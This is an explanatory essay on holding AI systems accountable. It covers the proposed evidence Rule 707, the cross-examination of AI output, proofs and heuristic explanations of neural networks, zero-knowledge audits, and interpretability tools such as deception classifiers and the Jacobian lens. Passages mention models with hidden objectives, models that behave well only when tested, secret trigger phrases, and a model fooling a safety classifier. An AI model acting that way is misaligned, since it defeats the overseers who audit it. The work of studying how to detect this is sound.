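The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the text as the committee revised it in May 2026. Furman is the judge who chairs the committee. The rule would apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, and the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. That party would have to establish that the output:

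1. will help the jury or judge who decides the facts;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

It would also have to give the other side fair notice. The committee considered three ways of proving reliability:

| Version | To have the output admitted | At the trial itself |
|---|---|---|
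| One | An expert must establish that it is reliable | No expert has to testify |
| Two | An expert ordinarily has to do so, but other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances | No expert has to testify |
| Three | An expert must establish that it is reliable | An expert must testify and face cross-examination |

Members preferred the second. The other proof could be convincing validation tests, in which researchers run the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes.

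The draft advises judges to exclude, in most cases, the output of systems that nobody can explain, because the party offering it will not have shown that the method is reliable. But an expert can overcome this objection by describing how the system was trained and proving, for instance through validation studies, that it seldom errs. The party must therefore show reliability, usually by explaining how the system works, but a good enough record of accuracy can replace the explanation.

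The guidance attributes the problem to a machine that has developed "the ability to program itself", which poorly describes how unexplainable systems arise. Ordinary training produces millions of unlabelled numbers without the machine programming anything. If judges took the phrase literally, the presumption against unexplainable systems would cover hardly any of them. If judges instead applied the presumption to every neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow, it would cover most modern AI, and validation would become the normal way to overcome it.

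A low error rate can mislead unless the tests resemble the case. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches one pair of different people in 1,000. A false match is unlikely if the police compare a photograph with one suspect whom they identified by other means, but if they search a database of 100,000 strangers, they should expect about 100. The draft guidance would have judges ask whether anyone had validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances.

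Judges would also consider whether outsiders could reproduce or audit the output, whether independent bodies had evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party had access to it. These conditions fit the contestability view because they help people probe and contest the output. Under the guidance, the opposing party should also receive enough information about how and why the process works. That party's expert has to be able to use the information, but the defendant and jurors need not understand the calculation. If a regulator went to court with a program's report that a language model had a concealed objective, the same approach would let her rely on the program's tested record, provided the developer could examine it.

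### Why Rule 707 has stalled

The rule has divided lawyers since the committee published its first version in August 2025. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report.

The Justice Department told the committee that it preferred to have no such rule. It considered the problem hypothetical and thought judges could already demand an expert when needed. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already encountering such evidence. She distinguished a tool that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI program that analyses the copy to infer relationships between people. The legal scholar Andrea Roth added that, under the present rules, a judge could let a witness with no expertise present such inferences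 without any test of their reliability.

Other critics feared that the rule would weaken existing safeguards. The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. A party that can have AI output admitted without an expert has less reason to hire one. The committee's revision partly answers this objection by ordinarily requiring an expert. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the original proposal as a way to stop parties from using AI to escape the standards for human experts.

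There was also disagreement about whether standards written for people suit machines. In hearing papers published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one commenter urged the committee to write separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language meant for human witnesses to models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, replied that a party often presents AI output through an expert, so a judge would have to apply one standard to the expert and another to the machine the expert used.

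Many commenters said that "machine-generated" was too broad for the evidence the rule should cover. The revision uses "artificial intelligence" instead, but takes its definition from a statute that includes any machine-based system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A spreadsheet that adds an applicant's income to twice her savings and recommends a loan seems to qualify. Anyone can read that formula, so the definition is not limited to systems that are hard to understand.

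On 7 May 2026, the committee agreed unanimously to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before going further. Furman's report therefore presented the rule to the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, for information only at the June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

At the consultation in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article from the law firm Baker Botts. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project. For now, the gap Roth described remains.

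### Cross-examination and the machine

Cross-examination lets an opposing lawyer question a witness under oath in front of the jury. She can ask what he relied on, confront him with earlier statements that contradict his testimony, and suggest that he has a motive to favour one side. The rule against hearsay protects this opportunity by generally barring a witness from repeating what another person told him as proof that it is true, because the lawyer cannot question that person.

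Lawyers disagree about how the hearsay rule should treat statements by AI systems. Furman's committee thought the rule probably didn't apply, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin, in the summary that Solum reproduces, argues for extending the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements, so that an officer could not simply tell the jury what ChatGPT had concluded. Some AI statements would still be admissible, and Bellin considers hearsay law surprisingly well suited to deciding which ones. But many hearsay exceptions depend on assumptions about people, such as that a business has good reason to keep accurate records. Courts would have to work out what comparable reasons there are to trust a model.

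The draft guidance for Rule 707 acknowledges the concern that a machine cannot be cross-examined, and suggests that judges warn juries against assuming that its output is reliable. Under the guidance, an opponent can challenge the output by presenting data or her own expert, or by showing that the system has given inconsistent results. For example, a lawyer with access to a face-recognition program could run it on 100 other photographs of the defendant and count how often it still recognised him, a test that would not work on a human witness because he would remember his previous answers.

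A Texas case shows what questioning can reveal when a human has relied on AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), another law firm's article, describes litigation over a deadly explosion at a Houston factory in 2020. The manufacturer 3M had hired an engineer to write an expert report in its defence. The day before he was due to answer questions under oath, the opposing lawyers received 14,000 pages of documents and found five that pointed to his use of ChatGPT. During the questioning, his side produced about 350 pages of his conversations with the chatbot, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

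The opposing lawyers later called the engineer to testify at trial. They told the jury that he had uploaded more than 200 case documents to ChatGPT and signed a report 90 percent written by AI. The jury returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to 3M. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the chatbot evidence mattered, and the account of how that evidence came to light relies on one of the lawyers who used it. No judge ruled on whether ChatGPT's output was reliable.

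The questioning was effective because the lawyers could ask the engineer what he had typed and why. Any juror could understand why his request was damaging without knowing how ChatGPT works. But a biased request can still produce a correct answer, so the lawyers discredited the engineer without showing that his report was wrong. They also could not put ChatGPT under oath and ask which documents had led it to a particular conclusion. If asked, it would have answered, but its answer might have had little to do with how it produced the report.

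They could have tested the output more directly by giving ChatGPT the same documents and asking it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it had argued for that conclusion just as confidently, the jury would have had reason to distrust the original report. An opponent needs the expert's prompts and documents to run this test, and American courts have not settled when the opponent can obtain them. The Texas court did not order anyone to disclose the engineer's conversations with ChatGPT. In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an environmental group to hand over its expert's prompts as part of her methodology, but the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that federal courts may treat prompts, uploads and responses as facts or data that an expert considered, which the other side can obtain.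 A draft written with AI may remain protected if the expert took a substantial part in writing it.

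## Explanations that can be checked without being read

A lawyer who cannot cross-examine a program can rerun it, but she learns only about the inputs she tries. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and nobody has to understand it to confirm that it is valid. A program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, no matter who wrote it. In adversarial review, such a proof would let a reviewer reach a finding from an explanation without reading it or trusting its author.

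Reading source code is a weak defence against a dishonest programmer. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that even experts often struggle to tell from source code what a program will do. The paper's footnotes describe an annual contest whose entrants write simple programs that secretly miscount votes or skim money from transactions, yet look innocent to programmers who inspect the code.

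Proofs also put the burden on the right party, because the company that supplies the software does the hard work of producing the proof. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given property, so a regulator cannot count on finding a proof herself. But a company can supply a proof with its software, and a customer can have the proof checked just before running the software.

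### Proofs about a neural network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in the random choices made during training and averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

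Gross and colleagues set out to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates any model's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so they measured a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

The simplest way to calculate the model's exact accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

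To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models did the task. A model gives more weight, or "attention", to larger numbers, and then copies the number that gets the most. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 40 gets roughly 41 times as much as a 37. They also showed that a model of this design must answer a complicated input correctly if it answers certain simpler ones correctly. For example, a proof that the model can handle (5, 12, 40, 7) only has to check inputs with the same maximum, the same last number and at most one other number, such as (5, 5, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7). The shortest proofs also group together all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for what the model copies from them.

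| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The third column measures understanding by counting the values that a proof still has to calculate after assuming a certain structure in the model, so a lower count means more understanding. Across 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding tended to be shorter, but shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees. Understanding could, however, strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. One refinement, which relied on knowing which parts of the model's calculation barely vary, raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

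The strength of a guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the model. Some of the short proofs treated attention as if it depended only on a number's size, which is nearly but not exactly true. Even among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models where this assumption was closer to the truth.

A reviewer could use this relationship to judge an explanation without reading it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case guarantee of the model's performance. If a developer submits a false explanation, the guarantee becomes weaker but remains true, so she harms only her own case. By contrast, a bank can choose a convenient SHAP explanation without weakening its case.

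However, Gross and colleagues analyzed a model to work out what it was doing before they wrote any short proofs. Their results show that an explanation can be checked without a human reading it, but people still had to find the explanation in these experiments.

The method also has trouble with larger models. The models tested had a single layer, and running every input was feasible only for up to four numbers. The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a proof ignores 100 small effects, each of which could shift the output by 1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total shift is typically about 10. But a proof has to allow for a shift of 100 unless it can rule out that all the effects push the output the same way. In one attempted proof, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless.

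### Explanations that stay open to revision

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because the digits look random, but nobody has proved it.

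ARC's alternative is the *heuristic explanation*, which treats things as unrelated until somebody points out a relationship. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Someone then proves that the digit for √101 is 5, and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. After twenty such arguments, the estimate reaches the true value, 78.

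Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can be undermined later if someone points out structure that it overlooked. This apparent weakness is useful in a dispute, because a reviewer can contest the developer's estimate by submitting another argument. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the model that picks the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

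A developer can mislead a reviewer by leaving things out. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Confirming this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the conditions separately takes about three million. But if the developer knows of a secret phrase that triggers all three at once, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator's output is only as sophisticated as the arguments it receives. The reviewer therefore needs enough access to the model to look for arguments the developer left out.

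She would also need a program that turns arguments into estimates, and no general one exists. Proof checking is a solved problem, but Christiano and colleagues are still working out what would make an estimator good. One of their principles is that it should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could calculate that its estimates were usually too low, it should already have raised them. For one test problem, they showed that meeting a precise version of this principle is computationally intractable for a simple class of estimators.

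### Scoring an explanation in bits

ARC scores a heuristic explanation by how much it leaves to chance. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one coin toss carries 1 bit and calling ten in a row carries 10. The score is a sum, and lower is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

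The first term counts the things the explanation takes as given that could have been otherwise. The second measures how lucky the result would still be if we knew only the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit process the same eight inputs separately, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

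| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 cases could be TRUE or FALSE. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input pairs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

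The next observation is that wherever one half has a NOT gate at the first layer, the other half has none, while at later layers the NOT gates in the two halves match. Recording this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits. This pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78 percent, an improvement that barely justifies the 15 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits and completes the explanation. The two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE, which is enough to make the final OR gate output TRUE.

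The score is hard to cheat. For example, a list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but the list itself would count as 256 bits. ARC generated the top half of the circuit at random and then copied it in negated form, so there was no further structure to find unless some had arisen by chance.

A person could check each of the 23 observations by hand and, in this circuit, also see why they add up. An explanation of a large network might contain millions of observations with no common pattern that anyone could put into words. She could still check any one of them without understanding the whole, but she couldn't check enough of them. If 1 percent of the steps in a million-step explanation are false, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly include a false one. If only one step is false, the sample has a 0.05 percent chance of including it, and one mismatched pair of gates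 can be enough to make a circuit like ARC's output FALSE. People can catch a careless explanation with spot checks, but a program has to check every step to catch a dishonest one.

ARC expects that the explanation of a neural network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and it wants to invent an algorithm that can use the explanation in their place.

### Results so far

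ARC now judges its methods against sampling, which means running a model on random inputs and averaging the results. It wants algorithms that use a model's weights to predict its average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. Sampling is poor at detecting rare behaviour. A regulator who tries a million inputs will probably miss behaviour that occurs once in a billion, but a widely used chatbot may receive a billion inputs.

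A single artificial neuron shows how one can predict an average without sampling. Suppose the neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

In a network with several layers, the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by tracking means, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics from each layer to the next. To reach a typical error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the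 network meets certain mathematical conditions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The algorithm did even better on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 percent when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation. But it often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not adapted the code to the hardware.

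These networks had random weights and had learned nothing, so a regulator would have no reason to examine one. ARC says its method relies on this randomness and would need an additional input, called "advice", to identify which statistics matter in a trained network.

Networks trained on real data raise another problem. A language model may complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". An analysis of the model might show how it retrieves the fact, but nothing in the model explains why Australia chose Canberra. An explanation therefore has to accept some regularities as facts the model learned about the world, and researchers need a principled way to decide which ones. An explanation that can accept "Canberra" might also accept "the model behaves well when people are testing it", when the real reason for that behaviour could be a hidden objective. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive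 director lists separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes among the organisation's most ambitious goals, and gives about a 10 percent chance of achieving those goals before AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* also gives less than a 50 percent chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

Another difficulty is that ARC does not require its algorithm to verify the advice it receives. This matters more for accountability than for ARC's own purpose of helping developers build safer models. In ARC's plan, a second program watches the training and writes the advice, so the advice is accurate if that program works. A regulator who got the advice from a developer would not have that assurance. ARC considers a version with verifiable advice, but this would multiply the algorithm's time limit by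 the number of parameters in the model, which can be many billions, and ARC doubts that so much computation is feasible. The regulator would probably have to run the second program herself during training, so she would need access long before any dispute arose.

### Proving that someone followed a secret rule

Another kind of formal check establishes whether an institution applied the rule it had fixed in advance, without requiring anybody to explain a model. Even if a bank publishes its lending rule, a refused applicant can still wonder whether the bank used that rule on her. Kroll and colleagues call the property she cares about *procedural regularity*, meaning that every decision follows the same rule and that nobody designed the rule to disadvantage a particular person. They propose to prove this with cryptography, even when the rule is secret.

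One of their tools, the commitment, works like a sealed envelope. The bank feeds its rule and a secret random number into a mathematical function and publishes the short code that comes out. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the bank cannot later produce a different rule that matches the code.

The other tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend tells him that they differ in colour. The man holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't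 know which is red.

Suppose a bank commits to the rule in the earlier loan example, which adds an applicant's income to twice her savings and requires a total of 60. The bank records one applicant's income as 40 and her savings as 5, refuses her, and sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives a refusal for those figures. A program on her phone can check the proof. She learns neither the formula nor the threshold, but she knows that the bank did not invent a rule for her. She can also see that her savings are really 10, not 5, and can demand a new decision based on the correct figure, along with a new proof.

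Cryptography can also protect the records regulators rely on. *Accountable Algorithms* warns that logs are ordinary files, which a company can rewrite to describe events that never happened. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to build logs whose integrity the public can verify. If the bank had to prove that every answer came from the committed model, it could not use a fairer model for the regulator's test files than for its customers.

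Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the US diversity visa lottery. An official could rerun the lottery program until a friend won, and the winning run would look legitimate even to someone who had the source code and the list of entrants. One remedy is to commit to the program and the list first, then take the random numbers from a public draw that no official controls.

These methods could also ease the conflict over trade secrets in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, where the Court of Justice's solution was to show the secret material to an authority or a court. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that trusted third parties are rarely practical for auditing machine learning, because they need scarce expertise, strong security and the confidence of both sides. It proposes zero-knowledge audits instead. Reviewers may need secrecy too. Bamberger, Canetti and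 colleagues (2023), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, note that people may learn to evade a regulator's algorithms if these must be disclosed. However, Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system that would let the public verify that secret government records comply with rules that are also secret.

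### Somebody has to state the property

Citizens could use such a system to confirm that their government had obeyed a law they had never read, but not to judge whether the law was just. Kroll and colleagues concede that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. For example, a bank could commit to a rule that penalises people from a particular postcode and prove that it applied the rule to everyone.

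Proofs about neural networks have the same limitation. Gross and colleagues can prove only properties that have a formal specification, which is easy to write for picking the largest number. Even for that task, a guarantee of average accuracy can hold while a model consistently fails on one kind of input. The models' copying mechanism was unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of such numbers, so a model could get all of them wrong and still be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If those inputs represented applicants from one small town, the guarantee could hold even if the model judged every one of them wrongly.

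A party with something to hide can choose what to prove. Kroll and colleagues say their techniques can show, for example, that a lender's rule ignores race. Even if that proof is flawless, the rule could still use postcode as a stand-in for race.

For dangers that nobody can define precisely, ARC suggests using another AI system to classify outputs as catastrophic or not. This classifier would serve as the specification, and the explanation would be used to estimate how often it flags an output as catastrophic. But people may not be able to read the classifier either, and ARC admits that a cleverer model might fool it.

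A defender of the readability requirement can therefore correctly insist that a person has to state the property and judge whether it is the right one. The contestability view has to accept this, but the specification is separate from the explanation. "This model is right at least 95 percent of the time" is a short sentence that a regulator can understand and criticise, while the proof behind it takes more than 30 million operations that she never needs to see. She has to be able to read the finding, which the contestability view already allows. Writing specifications may also improve public debate, because officials have to say what their rule is supposed to achieve. Once a bank has proved that it uses one rule for everybody, the regulator can use her test with paired postcodes to learn about that rule, and then argue about whether it is fair.

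This reply works much better for the loan applicant than for the auditor of a language model. People have argued about fair lending for decades and can state many of the properties they want. The auditor of the altered Haiku model was looking for a motivation that nobody had described to her, so she could not have asked for a proof of its absence. ARC's approach might eventually help, since a good explanation of why a model behaves well in training could also predict when it will stop doing so. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. To discover this, the auditor would have to specify honest answers, but she wouldn't have to guess the motive. So far, ARC's methods work only on random networks.

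A formal check would not satisfy European law on its own either, because a person in CK's position is entitled to an intelligible explanation. But it could ease the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. A bank could be required to accompany its readable explanation with a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation is true of the rule the bank committed to. If the bank told an applicant that 10 more in income would have secured the loan, her phone could confirm this by checking the proof. The bank could still leave out that 5 more in savings would also have been enough.

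## Internal representations that are not in words

ARC's methods do not yet work on trained networks, so an auditor who suspects a chatbot of a hidden objective has to use cruder tools. If she has the model's weights, she can record the activations that produce any answer and look for patterns in them. Some methods label a pattern with a word, but anyone disputing her findings can argue that the label is wrong.

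### Directions, classifiers and features

An activation in a language model usually contains several thousand numbers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article comparing methods of interpretation, reports that in many experiments, information about a concept behaves roughly like a *direction* among those numbers. A direction is another list of the same length. To measure how far an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. For example, with three numbers, the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) give a score of 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. Researchers can strengthen the concept by adding more of the direction to the activation, or remove it by subtracting 3.4 times the direction, which brings the score to zero.

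One way to find a direction is to compare averages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses this method. The researchers asked a model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The label comes from whoever chose the prompts. Suppose an auditor finds a "deception" direction by comparing lies with honest answers, and most of the lies in her sample concern money. The direction may then partly represent money. The developer can challenge her label by measuring how strongly the direction is present in honest answers about money and in lies about other subjects. He can also add the direction to the model's activations. If the model starts mentioning prices but doesn't lie more often, the label is probably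 wrong.

An *activation classifier* learns from labelled examples, such as activations from outputs that people have judged deceptive or honest. In its simplest form, training finds the direction that best separates the two groups and a cut-off score above which an output counts as deceptive. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a classifier measures only the concept its makers specified, and that it may detect information the model holds but does not use. A rival can test the classifier on examples that were not used in training. The rival should choose these examples, because a classifier trained on lies about money may detect other lies about money but miss lies about other subjects. The rival can also remove the direction from the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes, to find out whether the model uses the information.

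A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labelled examples, that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for each activation. For instance, it might rebuild one activation as 5 times feature 812 plus 2 times feature 30,417, with a small error. Researchers or a language model then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. A feature labelled "fraud" on the basis of its twenty strongest passages may also respond more weakly to bankruptcies, tax law and crime novels. A rival can check whether the label predicts which new passages activate the feature, including weakly. A rival can also train another dictionary on the same model. If nothing like feature 812 appears in it, the feature may reflect the method more than the model. But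 training a dictionary is expensive, so a reviewer with little money may have to rely on the developer's.

### Disputing a classifier's alarm

Suppose a regulator runs an activation classifier on 100,000 of a chatbot's outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The classifier catches 95 percent of the deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
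|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

As in the earlier example of a medical diagnosis, most of the flags are false alarms, and only 95 of the 2,093, or about 4.5 percent, are correct. If the regulator accuses the developer of deception because the classifier flagged one output, the developer can accept all the regulator's claims about the classifier and still reply that the accusation is probably false.

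A flag is still a reason to look more closely, because it raises the chance that an output is deceptive from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. The regulator could then apply a second test with the same error rates to the flagged outputs. It would confirm about 90 of the correct flags and 40 of the false ones, so about 69 percent of the outputs flagged twice would be deceptive. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both were trained on the same lies, they may make the same mistakes, so the developer should ask where the training examples came from.

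She might instead use the total number of flags to argue that the chatbot sometimes deceives people. A completely honest chatbot would produce about 2,000 flags, and this one produced 93 more. But a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent would explain the whole excess. To tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence, the two sides would need about 80,000 outputs that they agree are honest.

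The developer can also dispute the 95 percent figure, because researchers can measure it only on lies they know about, often ones they instructed a model to tell, and a model's unprompted lies may produce different activations. The regulator could reply that deception is more common than 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 10, about 84 percent of the flags would be correct. The two sides can seriously debate how much weight to give the classifier's output even though neither can read the pattern it responds to.

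### The Jacobian lens

An auditor has to know what she is looking for before she can train a classifier, and the auditors of the altered Haiku model did not know this. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, lists words for any activation without anyone naming a concept first. For every word or part of a word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

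The calculation measures the effect of tiny changes. If someone slightly alters one number in the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, the numbers in the final layer also shift a little, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

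In a single text, a pattern may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many contexts. To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by J_ℓ, which stands in for all the remaining layers. They then rescale the result and apply W_U, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each word:

scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

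The highest-scoring words are the readout, and each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one word.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the directions for "spider" and "ant" were (2, 1) and (0, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the activation (4, 2) would score 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 for "spider" and 4 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 for "ant", so "spider" would rank first. Because this activation is exactly twice the "spider" direction, a researcher can swap the concepts by replacing the activation with twice the "ant" direction, (0, 6). In a real activation, the swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged.

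The lens has an advantage in adversarial review because the link between a direction and a word comes from the model's own calculations, so a rival with the weights can recompute it. However, someone still chooses which words to report. Reading a 1,000-token transcript at 25 layters, with ten words per reading, gives 250,000 words, and a motivated reader could probably find "fraud" among them. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that some readouts make no sense to them. A reviewer should therefore say in advance which words she will count and where, and also count them in a comparison model.

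The vocabulary contains more words than an activation contains numbers, so combining enough word directions can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few word directions were strongly active at a time. They define the *J-space* as the set of activations that combine a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. The J-space part of an activation is the closest point to it in this set. In their measurements, that part accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations. Hugging Face's article points out that variation and information are different things, so it does not follow that the J-space holds a tenth of the model's information.

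### Changing the J-space and suppressing it

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must infer that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

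The model might also have represented the spider elsewhere. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for such intermediate concepts by averaging, without using the lens, and divided each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they also kept the concept's J-space content fixed. On these questions, the model's reasoning depended mostly on the small part inside the J-space, which was close to becoming words.

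Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space of a model that had read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

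In another experiment, a model continued a text whose lines were about equal in length, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the model ended its lines. But when asked how many characters a line contained, the model had numbers in its J-space and answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65.

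Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers, apart from words the model was already likely to produce next. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 could answer almost no questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. But it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also coped much better with mathematics problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

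### What outsiders could confirm

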